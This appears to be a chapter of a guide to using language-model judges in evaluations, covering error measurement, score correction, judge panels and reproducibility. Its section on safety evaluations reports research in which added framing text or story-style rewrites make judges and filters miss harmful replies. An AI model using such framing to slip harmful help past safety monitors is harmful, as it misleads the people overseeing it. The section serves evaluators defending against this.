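A judge that has a reference answer doesn't have to solve the question itself. In *Beyond Case Law* (2026), a judge graded legal answers against official ones, and two of the researchers graded the same answers by hand. The judge agreed with them in 88.3% of cases. It accepted 85% of the correct answers and rejected 97% of the wrong ones. Nearly all its errors were correct answers that it rejected, typically ones that were less specific than the reference.

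A reference can also introduce errors. *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026) reports that judges without references give wrong answers too much credit, while judges with only references give low scores to correct answers that the references omit. Averaging several judges doesn't remove an error that they all make. *Judging Against the Reference* (2026) examines cases in which a judge's own knowledge interferes with its instruction to grade against the reference. Such a judge may reach the right verdict when the reference is wrong, but the evaluator can't tell whether it applied the reference or its own knowledge.

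### Harmful answers and refusals

In safety evaluations, a judge often decides whether a reply helps with a harmful request or refuses it. These verdicts determine the reported success rate of jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. If the judge reacts to the style of a reply, a model can appear safer while providing as much harmful information as before.

*Style Over Substance* (2026) tested whether a short framing text, added before or after an unchanged reply, alters a judge's verdict. It used 600 replies, half of them harmful and half refusals. The framings barely affected most of the eight judges, but some judges were vulnerable to particular ones. Under one framing, GPT-4o-mini changed 19.9% of its correct "unsafe" verdicts to "safe", compared with 0.5% when the researchers simply repeated the test. A Claude model changed 0.4% under the same framing.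 Llama Guard 4, which companies use to filter harmful text, missed 12.3% of the harmful replies under another framing, while a second such filter was unaffected.

Taking the majority vote of three runs hardly helped, because GPT-4o-mini still changed 18.2% of the verdicts. Choosing another judge helped much more. Framings that changed the tone without adding a claim had an effect of at most 2.1%.

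Rewriting the whole reply can have a larger effect. In *Know Thy Judge* (2025), a model rewrote replies in other styles while keeping their meaning. When the replies read like stories, the share of harmful ones that a judge missed rose by up to 24 percentage points. Bullet points slightly improved the verdicts. Human verdicts on the rewritten replies hardly changed, which suggests that the rewrites had not removed the harmful details.

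Judges also make the opposite error. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) cites research in which judges relied more on malicious-sounding language than on whether a reply contained real harmful knowledge. A judge may therefore count a model as dangerous for writing something menacing but useless. The reported rate of harmful replies can be too high or too low, and the error may differ between models. Suppose two models each give harmful help on 100 of 500 requests, and the judge misses a fifth of one model's harmful replies because of their framing. That model's reported rate would be 16% instead of 20%, although both models are equally unsafe.

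Long agent transcripts are also hard to judge because the violation may be a single step among many. Dev and colleagues edited 16 transcripts to break a rule and another 16 to follow it. Claude Opus 4.5 missed five of the 16 violations, and GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro each missed two. Gemini 2.5 Pro also wrongly flagged four of the corrected transcripts. There are too few transcripts to rank the models reliably, but average accuracy would not show that Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro made opposite kinds of error.

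Strong judges do well on ordinary replies. In *Evaluating the Reliability and Fidelity of Automated Judgment Systems*, Biskupski and Kleber (2026) tested 37 models with five kinds of prompt on 534 items about harmful behavior, illegal activity, jailbreaks, truthfulness and similar topics. With a suitable prompt, GPT-4o, several open models with at least 32 billion parameters and a few smaller ones agreed closely with human labels. However, only one person labeled the items, and the study did not test attempts to fool the judge. It also had to exclude three OpenAI models because content filters blocked some inputs. Evaluators need to count such missing verdicts because the blocked items are likely to be the most harmful.

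### Judges compared with people

Model judges are best compared with the people who would otherwise do the grading. On RuVerBench, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 94.7 on research reports, against a human reference score of 94.5, and GPT-5.4 scored 89.4 on coding transcripts, against 90.5. This comparison probably favors the people, because the final labels came from two groups of human annotators and a review of their disagreements. The best judges are therefore about as accurate as a trained person on a narrow question with the evidence supplied.

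Peng and colleagues had first removed criteria that were subjective, ambiguous or impossible to check, though many real rubrics contain such criteria. The scores also depended heavily on the choice of judge. Llama-3.1-8B scored 52 on the research reports, barely better than guessing.

The remaining errors were of two main kinds. Sometimes a judge accepted partial evidence as proof that the work met the whole criterion. In one example, an assistant that was supposed to keep its instructions hidden correctly refused to reveal a secret key but quoted the hidden rule as its reason, and the judge still passed it. Other times, a judge added requirements that weren't in the criterion. GPT-5.4 tended to be too strict with coding transcripts and too lenient with research reports, so an evaluator can't apply the same correction for strictness to every kind of task.

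How judges compare with people depends on the task. Yang, Hou and Yang also measured both with kappa. On PandaLM, a set of general comparisons, the best judge scored 0.75 and people scored 0.92. On a set of technical questions, the best judge scored 0.62 and people scored 0.56. METR's study of open-source maintainers showed that people are inconsistent in ordinary work too.

People and judges don't necessarily make the same errors, though. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) had both rate how wordy a set of answers was. The judges' ratings correlated at 0.87 with the actual length, and the people's at 0.44. Length is a reasonable basis for rating wordiness, and relying on it isn't the same as preferring long answers. But people evidently responded to something else as well, perhaps whether the words were necessary. The paper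 also warns that using a panel of judges doesn't remove biases that the judges share. Several people's different preferences can balance out, but a single judge applies the same preferences to all 5,000 answers.

As models have become stronger, judges have generally become less sensitive to position and length, and the best now recognize correct answers to much harder questions. Self-preference shows no such trend, and sensitivity to framing varies from one judge to the next. New versions aren't always more accurate, either. Yang, Hou and Yang compared four successive MiniMax releases on four datasets and found no significant improvement from any release to the next. A new judge may still make different mistakes from the old one, so a team that replaces its judge should regrade the earlier answers before comparing scores.

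## Setting up a judge, measuring its error and correcting the score

A judge's error rates depend on the task, the prompt and the models it grades, so an evaluator has to measure those rates on the answers being graded. The evaluator can then often use them to correct the judge's score, and can tell when the judge is too inaccurate for any correction to help.

### Writing the prompt

The prompt should ask about one criterion and have a yes-or-no answer. In the refund example, one question for the judge was whether the reply agrees with the payment records. The prompt could look like this:

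```
Does the reply agree with the payment record?

Answer "yes" if the record supports everything the reply says about the refund.
Answer "no" if it does not, or if the reply never mentions the refund.
Answer "cannot tell" if the record is missing.
Ignore tone, length, spelling and layout.

Example: the record says "pending".
"Your refund is on its way" agrees. "You have your money back" does not.

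Quote the words that decide the question, then give your answer on the last line.

Payment record: {record}
Reply: {reply}
```

Without the clause about replies that never mention the refund, an empty reply would pass, because it contains nothing that the record contradicts. The example settles a borderline case that two readers might decide differently. The quotation helps a person check the verdict quickly.

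Judges tend to be more lenient when they check many rules together. In *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters*, Liao, Nadeem and colleagues describe a chatbot's reply that encouraged a parent to give a 10-year-old melatonin for sleep. Claude Haiku 5.5 found that the reply broke a rule against regulated advice when the prompt contained only that rule. When the prompt contained OpenAI's Model Spec, a long set of rules that includes this one, the same judge found no violation. All the judges in the study became less consistent as the set of rules grew, and asking for structured reasoning did not reliably help. The disagreement between the two verdicts doesn't show which was right, but a verdict on one rule shouldn't depend on how many others are in the prompt. Checking each rule separately costs more, since ten rules on 1,000 answers take 10,000 calls.

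If yes or no is too coarse, a three-level scale is easier to defend than a ten-level one. *Conversation-as-Data RAG* (2026) cites an earlier benchmark in which GPT-4 scored answers from 1 to 10. When compared with human scores, GPT-4's scores formed only three groups (1–2, 3–5 and 6–10), so a 9 did not reliably mean a better answer than a 7. The paper's own judge gives 0, 1 or 2 points.

For a question with a known answer, the prompt should include the reference answer and an instruction to accept other wordings of it. In the refund prompt, the payment record serves as the reference answer. If the judge compares two answers, it should see them in both orders, and the evaluator should decide in advance how to count conflicting verdicts.

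The evaluator also needs a rule for output that contains no usable verdict. Yang, Hou and Yang had pairs of judges debate which of two answers was better, and accuracy rose by up to 32 percentage points between the first round and the last. But their program counted an unreadable first verdict as a vote for answer A and kept no record of how often this happened, so nobody can tell how much of the gain came from the debate. It is safer to store such output, count it separately and report the number.

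In October 2026, Google published guidance on auditing judges. Google recommends having the judge grade the same outputs several times, because large swings between runs suggest that the rubric is too ambiguous (reported in Lagonsin, 2026, *Google warns LLM judges are biased & unreliable*).

The evaluator can revise the prompt on a small set of labeled answers, but should finalize the prompt, the judge model and its settings before seeing any model's score. Otherwise the evaluator could easily choose wording that favors a preferred model, even without meaning to. The judge's error has to be measured on new labels, because the chosen prompt may have done well on the old ones partly by luck. Suppose an evaluator tries ten prompts on the same 50 labels, and each would agree with people on 85% of answers in the long run. If the prompts' errors are unrelated, the best of the ten will agree with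 people on about 92% of those 50 answers by chance.

### Collecting hand labels

Once the prompt is final, qualified people label a random sample of the answers. They shouldn't see the judge's verdict or the name of the model that wrote the answer, since either could influence them. The sample has to include answers from every model in the comparison, because the judge may make different errors on each model's answers.

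A sample that isn't random can be misleading. Suppose a judge passed 900 answers and failed 100. People label 50 of each and find 5 wrong answers among the passes and 40 among the fails. In this sample, the judge seems to have caught 40 of 45 wrong answers, a specificity of 89%. But the 50 passes stand for 900 answers, of which about 90 are wrong, and the 50 fails stand for 100, of which about 80 are wrong. The judge therefore caught about 80 of 170 wrong answers, or 47%. Labeling equal numbers of passes and fails is a reasonable way to find more errors, as long as the evaluator weights each group by the number of answers it stands for.

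The number of labels an evaluator needs depends on whether right or wrong answers are rarer, and how rare they are. If a model is right 90% of the time, a random sample of 100 answers contains about 10 wrong ones. A judge that rejects 8 of those 10 has a measured specificity of 80%, but the true figure could be from about 44% to 97%.

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) suggests labeling about ten correct and ten wrong answers first, then using the results to decide which kind to label more of. If a judge passes 70% of answers and its false-pass rate is twice its false-fail rate, the paper's rule divides 200 labels into about 125 correct answers and 75 wrong ones. This split is easiest to get from older answers that people have already graded, since nobody knows which new answers are wrong until someone labels them.

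### Why percent agreement misleads

The simplest way to compare a judge with people is to count how often they agree. This works badly when most answers pass. Suppose people label 100 replies and find 90 correct and 10 wrong. Here are three possible judges:

| | Correct replies accepted (of 90) | Wrong replies rejected (of 10) | Agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | 90 | 0 | 90% | 0 |
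| Judge 2 | 88 | 2 | 90% | 0.24 |
| Judge 3 | 82 | 8 | 90% | 0.56 |

Judge 1 passes everything, so it is useless for finding bad replies, yet it agrees with people as often as Judge 3 does. Cohen's kappa separates the three by subtracting the agreement expected by chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Judge 3 passes 84 replies, 82 correct and 2 wrong, and fails 16. People pass 90 and fail 10, so the judge agrees with them on 90 of the 100 replies. If the two sets of verdicts were unrelated, both would pass a reply with probability 0.90 × 0.84 = 0.756, and both would fail it with probability 0.10 × 0.16 = 0.016. Chance agreement is therefore 0.772, and kappa is (0.90 − 0.772) / (1 − 0.772), or 0.56. Lagonsin reports that Google's guidance recommends chance-corrected measures because a lenient judge can look accurate when most of the test items are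 valid.

Kappa's own weakness is that it changes with the share of correct answers. If Judge 3 had the same error rates on a set where half of the replies were wrong, its kappa would be 0.71. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, instead uses Youden's J, which is sensitivity + specificity − 1. A perfect judge has a J of 1, and a judge whose verdicts are unrelated to correctness has a J of 0. Judge 3 has a J of 0.71 on either set. Evaluators should also report sensitivity and specificity, because two judges with the same J can make opposite kinds of error.

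### When qualified people disagree

All these measures treat one human verdict per answer as correct. If two people disagree, the first thing to try is rewriting the criterion, but some doubtful cases will remain.

Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, point out that a rater may consider more than one verdict reasonable. Suppose ten raters decide whether the tone of a reply suits a frustrated customer. Five are sure that it does and five are sure that it doesn't. For another reply, all ten think either verdict is reasonable, but they have to choose one, and five say yes and five say no. Both replies get the same recorded votes, although the raters disagree only about the first. Guerdan and colleagues prove that nobody can recover this difference from forced choices unless the instructions specify how to choose when more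 than one verdict seems reasonable.

Forced choices can therefore lead an evaluator to pick the wrong judge. If people and a judge both find either label reasonable, but the people usually choose "not toxic" and the judge usually chooses "toxic", they will seem to disagree. In the March 2025 version of the paper, when the researchers compared forced choices on a toxicity task, Claude 3.5 Sonnet ranked first of eight judges and Mistral Small ranked seventh. When they compared all the labels that raters would consider reasonable, Mistral Small ranked first.

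A simple fix is to give both the people and the judge a third option, "either verdict is reasonable". The evaluator decides before grading how to count those answers. A company that filters harmful text may want to treat every doubtful reply as harmful, while someone comparing two help-desk models could leave out the doubtful replies and report how many there were.

### Correcting the score

A judge passes the correct answers that it accepts and the wrong answers that it fails to reject. If the true pass rate is t, then

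observed rate = t × sensitivity + (1 − t) × (1 − specificity)

Collecting the terms that contain t gives

observed rate = t × (sensitivity + specificity − 1) + (1 − specificity)

and solving for t gives

true pass rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this formula in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect screening test. Lee and colleagues apply it to model judges.

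Suppose a judge with a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.80 passes 70% of a model's answers. The corrected rate is (0.70 + 0.80 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.80 − 1) = 0.50 / 0.70, or about 71%. The correction is small because the judge's false passes and false fails nearly cancel at this score. If the judge passes 30% of a weaker model's answers, the corrected rate is about 14%. This judge overrates every model whose true score is below about 67% and underrates every model above it.

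The formula can also return impossible values. If the same judge passed 95% of a model's answers, the corrected rate would be 107%. A judge that accepts 90% of correct answers should not pass more than about 90% of any large set. A 95% pass rate therefore suggests that the measured error rates don't apply to this model.

The correction divides by Youden's J, so it works badly for poor judges, whose J is low. An error of one point in the observed rate shifts the corrected score by about 1.4 points when J is 0.7 and by 10 points when J is 0.1.

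A corrected score needs a confidence interval that accounts for chance in both which answers the judge graded and which answers people labeled. Lee and colleagues provide a formula for this interval and tested it on votes from Chatbot Arena, a site where users choose the better of two anonymous models' replies. With GPT-4.1-mini as the judge, their 95% intervals contained the true win rate in 95% to 99% of trials for each of six models. The intervals were 18 to 27 percentage points wide on average, which is too wide to separate models of similar quality.

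### A judge that reverses the ranking

The correction is most important when a judge treats two models differently. Suppose Model A is right more often than Model B, but the judge likes B's style and accepts more of its answers, both correct and wrong:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| True pass rate | 65% | 60% |
| Sensitivity | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| Specificity | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| Correct answers passed, as a share of all answers | 58.5% | 57% |
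| Wrong answers passed, as a share of all answers | 7% | 16% |
| Judge's score | 65.5% | 73% |

B is 5 points worse than A but appears 7.5 points better. Grading more answers would only make the evaluator more confident of the wrong ranking. Correcting both scores with the judge's error rates on A's answers widens B's false lead, giving A 65% and B 76%. The evaluator gets the correct scores, 65% for A and 60% for B, only by using the judge's error rates on each model's own answers.

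Fiedler found a reversal like this in real data, on biology questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. Google's Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 points more accurate than Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 7B, but the judge, Mistral Large, scored it 12.7 points lower. Correcting the scores with one shared set of error rates widened that gap to 33 points, with a confidence interval that excluded zero. With separate error rates for each model, the estimated difference was close to zero, but the interval ran from −64 to +53 points. The judge's J was 0.38 for Qwen and only 0.09 for Gemma, so its verdicts contained almost no information about which of Gemma's answers were right.

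A large difference in J between two models therefore suggests that they shouldn't share error rates, but a small difference doesn't make sharing safe. On mathematics questions, the two models were almost equally accurate, and the differences in J were small enough to be due to chance. Correcting the scores with shared error rates still put Gemma 6 to 9 points behind, depending on the judge.

A judge can also reverse a ranking without any preference for style. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, prove this for questions with two possible answers, when the judge marks an answer correct only if it matches its own. A model then loses a point on every question that it gets right and the judge gets wrong. Suppose the judge gets 80 of 100 such questions right. Models C and D get the same 80 right, plus 5 more for C and 15 more for D. C matches the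 judge on 95 questions, the 80 that both get right and the 15 that both get wrong. D matches it on only 85, because they both get only 5 wrong. The judge therefore gives C a score of 95 and D a score of 85, although C's true score is 85 and D's is 95.

### Combining the judge with hand labels

Prediction-powered inference is another way to use hand labels. It starts from the judge's pass rate on the unlabeled answers and adds the average difference between people and judge on the labeled ones:

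estimate = judge's rate on unlabeled answers + (people's rate − judge's rate on labeled answers)

Suppose the judge passes 700 of 1,000 unlabeled answers, or 70%. People label another 200 random answers from the same model and find 140 correct, also 70%, and 60 wrong. The judge accepts 126 of the correct answers and 12 of the wrong ones, so its sensitivity is again 0.90 and its specificity 0.80. It passes 138 of the 200, or 69%. The corrected estimate is the judge's pass rate on the unlabeled answers plus the difference between the human and judge rates on the labeled ones, or 70% + (70% − 69%) = 71%.

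A refinement called PPI++ starts from the people's rate and adds only a fraction of the difference between the judge's rates on the two sets. The fraction depends on how closely the judge's verdicts follow the hand labels. Here it is about 0.57, while for a useless judge it would be close to zero and leave only the hand labels. The same data give these results:

| Method | Estimate | 95% interval |
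|---|---|---|
| Judge's score, uncorrected | 70% | 67% to 73% |
| The 200 hand labels alone | 70% | 64% to 76% |
| Correction formula | 71% | 63% to 79% |
| Prediction-powered inference | 71% | 65% to 77% |
| PPI++ | 71% | 66% to 75% |

The first interval is the narrowest because it does not account for the judge's errors. The correction formula gives a wider interval than the hand labels alone, so an evaluator who used that formula would have done better to use only the hand labels.

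Lee and colleagues worked out that if a judge's sensitivity and specificity are equal, both must exceed about 85% before the corrected score can be more precise than one based on the hand labels alone. At that level, the corrected score is more precise only for models that score near 50%. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena votes met the condition, although stronger ones such as Claude Opus 4.6 came closer. On AlpacaEval, where judging was easier, GPT-4.1-mini met it.

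They also give an example in which about 200 hand labels produce an interval narrower than ten points. But the judge in that example passes 30% of the answers and has a specificity of 0.70, so the corrected score is zero and the half of the interval below zero is cut off. By the same formula, an interval that narrow would require about 350 labels for the judge in the table above, even if that judge graded an unlimited number of answers.

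One advantage of the correction formula is that the labeled answers can come from a set with a different share of correct ones. Suppose a team reuses labels from an earlier version of its model. People marked 50% of those answers correct and the judge marked 55%, so prediction-powered inference would subtract 5 points from the judge's 70% for the new version and report 65%. The correction formula still gives 71%, provided the judge's error rates haven't changed. They may well have changed if the new version writes in a different style. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) proposes a method that builds the judge's error rates into the estimate and can let them vary between kinds of output.

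For most comparisons, the best choice is PPI++ with fresh labels for each model. It did best in Fiedler's tests, but even PPI++ was far off on the biology comparison. It put the right model ahead but estimated the difference at about 14 points when it was really 4.8, and most of its intervals excluded the true value. When J is close to zero, the evaluator needs a better judge or has to rely on the hand labels.

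### How many hand labels a judge can save

In the worked example, PPI++ with 200 hand labels is about as precise as 330 hand labels without a judge. Using the judge saves about 40% of the hand labeling, which is useful but much less than people expect from a grader that can score every output.

Dorner and colleagues prove a limit on this saving. If the judge is no more accurate at grading than the model is at answering, no unbiased method can save more than half of the hand labels, even if the judge grades an unlimited number of answers.

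Suppose a model gets 900 of 1,000 answers right, and the judge grades 90% of the correct answers and 90% of the wrong ones correctly. The judge then fails 90 correct answers and 90 wrong ones, so half of its fails are mistakes. People still have to find out how many of those 180 answers are wrong, and the judge can reduce the number of human labels needed by at most 39%.

The proof assumes that each answer is either right or wrong, that people label a random sample, and that the judge is no better at judging than the model is at answering. Choosing the sample more cleverly helped little in the researchers' experiments. A better judge helps more. If it makes half as many mistakes as the model, the maximum saving rises from half of the labels to three quarters. On MMLU and MT-Bench, right-or-wrong verdicts saved less than half of the labels, except when leading judges graded the much weaker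 Llama 2 7B.

The judges in these experiments date from 2024, but newer ones don't remove the limit, because the models they grade have improved too. The practical solution is to make judging easier than the task. In the refund example, the judge only compares a reply with the payment record, so it may be right far more often than the agent.

The researchers also show that a judge can agree with people on 90% of a model's answers and still give that model a score ten points too high or too low. With that level of agreement, two models' scores would have to differ by more than 20 points to guarantee that the judge ranks them correctly.

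### Panels of judges

A panel of judges, like repeated votes by one judge, helps only if its members make different mistakes. If three judges are each right 80% of the time and their errors are unrelated, the majority is right 90% of the time. But suppose one answer in ten contains a plausible mistake that misleads all three, while their other errors are unrelated. Each judge is still right 80% of the time, but the majority is right only 87% of the time. Adding more judges with the same weakness could not raise that above 90%.

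In practice, votes share many errors, whether they come from one judge or several. In the tests by Yang, Hou and Yang, the smallest Qwen3 judge was right on 46.3% of the tricky pairs with one vote, 47.5% with three and 48.2% with five. Podkopaev (2026), in *When LLM judges agree, should we believe them?*, recommends giving less weight to judges whose outputs are highly correlated. If three of five judges come from one model family and nearly always vote the same way, the three together should count for little more than one judge.

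Google's guidance recommends using at least two different models to judge the same output. Disagreements between them show which answers a person should read, but agreement is less informative because both models may have missed the same mistake. The evaluator should check the models' combined verdicts against hand labels and measure their sensitivity and specificity, as for a single judge.

Panels may be more useful for finding rare failures. Suppose 10 of 100,000 messages are harmful, and a judge wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones. It will produce about 1,000 false alarms for 10 real cases. MagicSchool, a company that makes AI tools for schools, had this problem with the judges that monitor its products. Russell (2026), in *When Evaluators Cry Wolf*, reports that only 0.6% of their flags were right. The company then flagged a message only if several repeated runs all failed it, chose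 the judge model separately for each of its 21 evaluators, and softened the rubrics. The share of correct flags rose to 49%.

These changes happened at the same time, so the panels may account for only part of the improvement. Requiring a unanimous vote can only reduce the number of flags, which makes it easier to miss real failures. MagicSchool checked for this with a synthetic set of egregious failures, and its judges caught all of them, but they may still miss subtler ones.

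### Checking the judge again

A judge that runs for months needs fresh hand labels because the answers it grades change, and the judge model may change too. Netflix uses a judge to check AI-written sentences that explain why it recommends a title. FORSMILE's *NetflixのAI審査員（LLM-as-a-Judge）* (2026), an account of a post on Netflix's technology blog, reports that people regrade about 300 items a week. If the judge's verdicts drift from theirs, the team adjusts the judge's rubric again, and a person must approve each change before it takes effect. Netflix also compares the judge's reasons with people's written reasons, since a judge that rejects a bad sentence for the wrong reason may accept the next bad one.

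Even with 300 labels a week, a team detects changes slowly when most answers are good. If 10% of the sentences are bad, the weekly sample contains about 30 of them. A fall in specificity from 80% to 70% means that the judge misses nine bad sentences instead of six, which could easily happen by chance. Over four weeks it would miss 36 instead of 24, which is much harder to explain by chance. When the team considers a new judge model, it can also reuse the older labels by running that model on the same answers and comparing the two judges' error rates.

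## Running and reporting an evaluation so that others can repeat it

When people call an evaluation reproducible, they can mean three things. One is regrading, in which someone grades the saved answers again and gets the same number. Another is rerunning, in which someone gives the model the same items again and gets a similar number. The last is interpretation, which means that a reader can find out from the items, the grading rules and the transcripts what the number means. The choice of grader affects all three:

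| Grader | Regrading | Rerunning | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Functional test | Same number, if the code and the software it needs stay the same | Adds no variation, unless the test uses a live website, today's date or a time limit | Anyone who reads code can look up the conditions |
| Model judge | Perhaps a different number, or none if the judge is no longer available | Adds the judge's variation to the model's | Anyone can read the instructions, but the judge's explanations may not match what determined its verdicts |
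| Person | Another person may disagree | Adds differences between people, and costs as much each time | People can answer questions about their verdicts |

Functional tests have the clearest advantage in regrading. They help less with rerunning, because much of the variation there comes from how the evaluator runs the model.

### What changes a score when the model stays the same

The wording and layout of a prompt can change a model's score. Open Evals found differences of up to 7 points for the same model on prompts with the same meaning. Such prompts may differ only in whether the options begin with "A" or "A.". Meta's Llama 3.1 models lost points on the Open LLM Leaderboard's mathematics test because they had overfitted to GSM8K's format and did not adapt to the one in the prompt's worked examples. The number and order of worked examples can also change a score, as can the chat template,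 which is the set of markers that a model expects around each message.

Two evaluators can also use the same name for different metrics. Suppose the question is how long a customer has to return a kettle, and the reference answer is "30 days". Open Evals found several versions of "exact match" in real evaluation code, and they would grade these answers differently:

| What the code compares | "30 Days." | "30 days after purchase" | "The limit is 30 days" |
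|---|---|---|---|
| The whole text | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| The whole text, ignoring capitals and punctuation | Pass | Fail | Fail |
| The beginning of the text | Fail | Pass | Fail |
| The end of the text | Fail | Fail | Pass |

Another version ignores the model's written answer and computes the probability the model assigns to each listed option, passing the item if the reference answer scores highest. A model can pass this way even if it would have written something else when answering freely. A reader who wants to repeat a score therefore needs the code as well as the name of the metric.

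Limits on length, which developers measure in tokens (words or pieces of words), affect some models more than others. A reasoning model may write thousands of tokens before its answer, and if it reaches the limit first, it fails an item it might have solved. The same limit is stricter in some languages because most of the text used to design a model's tokens is usually English. A sentence in Burmese can take many more tokens than its English translation.

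#### Why identical requests get different answers

A model can answer identical requests differently even at a temperature of zero, when it should always choose the most probable next token.

Part of the reason is that computers round numbers, so the order of additions can matter. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a forum summary of a 2025 post by the AI company Thinking Machines, gives this example:

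(0.1 + 10<sup>20</sup>) − 10<sup>20</sup> = 0

0.1 + (10<sup>20</sup> − 10<sup>20</sup>) = 0.1

In the first line, 0.1 is so small beside 10<sup>20</sup> that it disappears in the rounding.

In a passage that Willison (2025) quotes, Thinking Machines attributes different answers to the same prompt to changes in how many other people are using the server. A server processes several requests together in a batch, and the batch is larger when the server is busier. The size of the batch changes how the server divides up its sums, which changes the rounding. When two tokens are almost equally probable, the change in rounding can decide which one the model writes, and the rest of the answer may then differ too. The usual explanation was that a graphics chip does many calculations at once and they finish in an unpredictable order, but the company points out that a model's calculation usually contains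 no step where the finishing order would matter.

A model's results can also change with batch size, the number of requests processed together, on servers without graphics chips. Thinking Machines published code that prevents this. Evaluators who run a model on their own machines can use such code or keep the batch size fixed, but customers of a hosted model can't control how busy the server is. Open Evals adds that the type of chip, the software that runs the model and the precision of its numbers also affect results. All of this applies to a model judge as well as to the model it grades.

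### The same model in two test setups

For agents, the test setup can matter more than anything else on this list. The best-documented case is ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzle games. The model gets no instructions, so it has to work out the rules and the goal by playing. Its score depends on how many actions it needs compared with people.

OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) examines why the company's model GPT-5.6 Sol did badly on the benchmark. The official setup discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again each time. Once the record of play exceeded 175,000 characters, the setup also dropped the oldest messages. OpenAI turned on two settings that it uses in its products. One keeps the reasoning, and the other, called compaction, summarizes old messages instead of dropping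 them. On the public games, the score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model wrote about a sixth as many tokens.

OpenAI naturally prefers a setup in which its model does well. According to The Decoder, ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark, replied that a standard setup without any one company's settings keeps comparisons fair. But in September it tested OpenAI's next model, GPT-6 Astra, both ways. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports a best score of 62.7% with the standard setup and 99.9% with one adapted to OpenAI's models. The adapted run also cost less, about $19,000 instead of $26,000.

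GPT-6 Astra scored between 17.5% and 62.7% with the standard setup, depending on how much reasoning ARC Prize allowed, but at least 96.7% at every reasoning level with the adapted setup. Someone who had only the standard results would think that the model needs a lot of reasoning to play well.

In November, GPT-6.2 Astra still scored higher with the adapted setup (100%) than with the standard one (70.3%), according to the ARC Prize announcement that Mowshowitz quotes in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026).

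ARC Prize's *Results*, a table of scores for many models, lists only the 100% for GPT-6.2 Astra and doesn't name the setup. It lists Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.72%. That score presumably also comes from an adapted setup, because Mowshowitz's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (November 2026) puts the model at 79% on the standard one. Astra is therefore about 2 points ahead in the table but about 9 points behind on the standard setup. Comparing Astra's 100% from the table with Fable's 79% from elsewhere would show a 21-point gap that comes mostly from the different setups.

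ARC Prize now reports results from both the standard and the adapted setup because they measure different things. The standard setup compares models using the same minimal interface. The adapted setup measures what a model can do with the features its developer built for it, which is more useful to a company that will use those features.

A shared setup can suit one model better than another. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2026), by Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, compares two setups for browsing the web, BrowserUse and SeeAct. Claude models did better with BrowserUse, and OpenAI's models did better with SeeAct. If an evaluator had used only one setup, that choice could have determined which company's models scored higher.

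### When the judge changes or disappears

A team that replaces its judge can get different scores for the same answers. When Yang, Hou and Yang replaced the smallest Qwen3 judge with the next larger one, the share of correct verdicts on LLMBar's tricky pairs rose from 46% to 62%. But on PandaLM's general comparisons, even the largest Qwen3 judge did no better than the smallest.

The team may not know that its judge has changed. Kapoor and colleagues found that some companies replaced a model without notice while keeping its name. They also found that OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to other companies, could by default supply versions with different numerical precision under one name. Once a company withdraws a hosted model, nobody outside the company can use that judge to recompute an old score or grade a new model on the same scale.

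The easiest way to let others check a result is to store every answer and verdict, along with the judge's raw output. Anyone can then recompute the original average exactly and look up the verdict on a particular answer, but they can't use the stored verdicts to grade a new model.

Requesting a fixed version of a hosted judge, usually one with a date in its name, prevents an ordinary update from changing the scores. The evaluator still depends on the company hosting the judge to keep that version available and unchanged.

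An open-weight judge, one whose files anyone can download, avoids dependence on a hosting provider, which is why Clémentine Fourrier recommended such judges in 2024. The evaluator can keep a copy and publish the exact settings, so others can regrade the same answers years later. But the best open-weight judge for a task may be less accurate than the best hosted one, so the evaluator should first compare both judges' grades with hand labels.

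Most teams will eventually want to change judges, and they then need to regrade a fixed set of answers with the new judge. Suppose the old judge passed 350 of an old model's 500 answers, or 70%, and the new judge passes 375 of a new model's 500 answers, or 75%. When the new judge regrades the old model's saved answers, it passes 370, or 74%. Four of the five percentage points between the original scores therefore came from the change of judge. The team still has to check the new judge against hand labels for both models.

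Storing the answers and the judge's verdicts is worthwhile in every evaluation. A public ranking that many people want to repeat also has good reason to use an open-weight judge. A company testing its own product can usually rely on a fixed version of a hosted judge and regrade the answers whenever it changes the judge.

### How much of a score is chance

The standard error measures how much a score would typically vary if the evaluator drew a new set of similar items. For a pass rate p on n unrelated items, it is

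standard error = √(p(1 − p) / n)

A model that passes 70% of 500 items has a standard error of √(0.7 × 0.3 / 500) = 0.0205, or about 2 points. The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors in each direction, so the result is 70% ± 4 points. Halving the width of the interval requires four times as many items. With 100 items, which Open Evals gives as the usual minimum for an automatic benchmark, the interval is ±9 points.

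The formula gives misleading intervals near 0% and 100%. A model that passes all 50 items would get an interval of ±0, as if it were certain to pass the next one. The Wilson interval, which Yang, Hou and Yang use, runs from about 93% to 100% in this case.

These intervals cover only chance, not errors by the grader, contamination or the choice of prompt format.

#### Running each item several times

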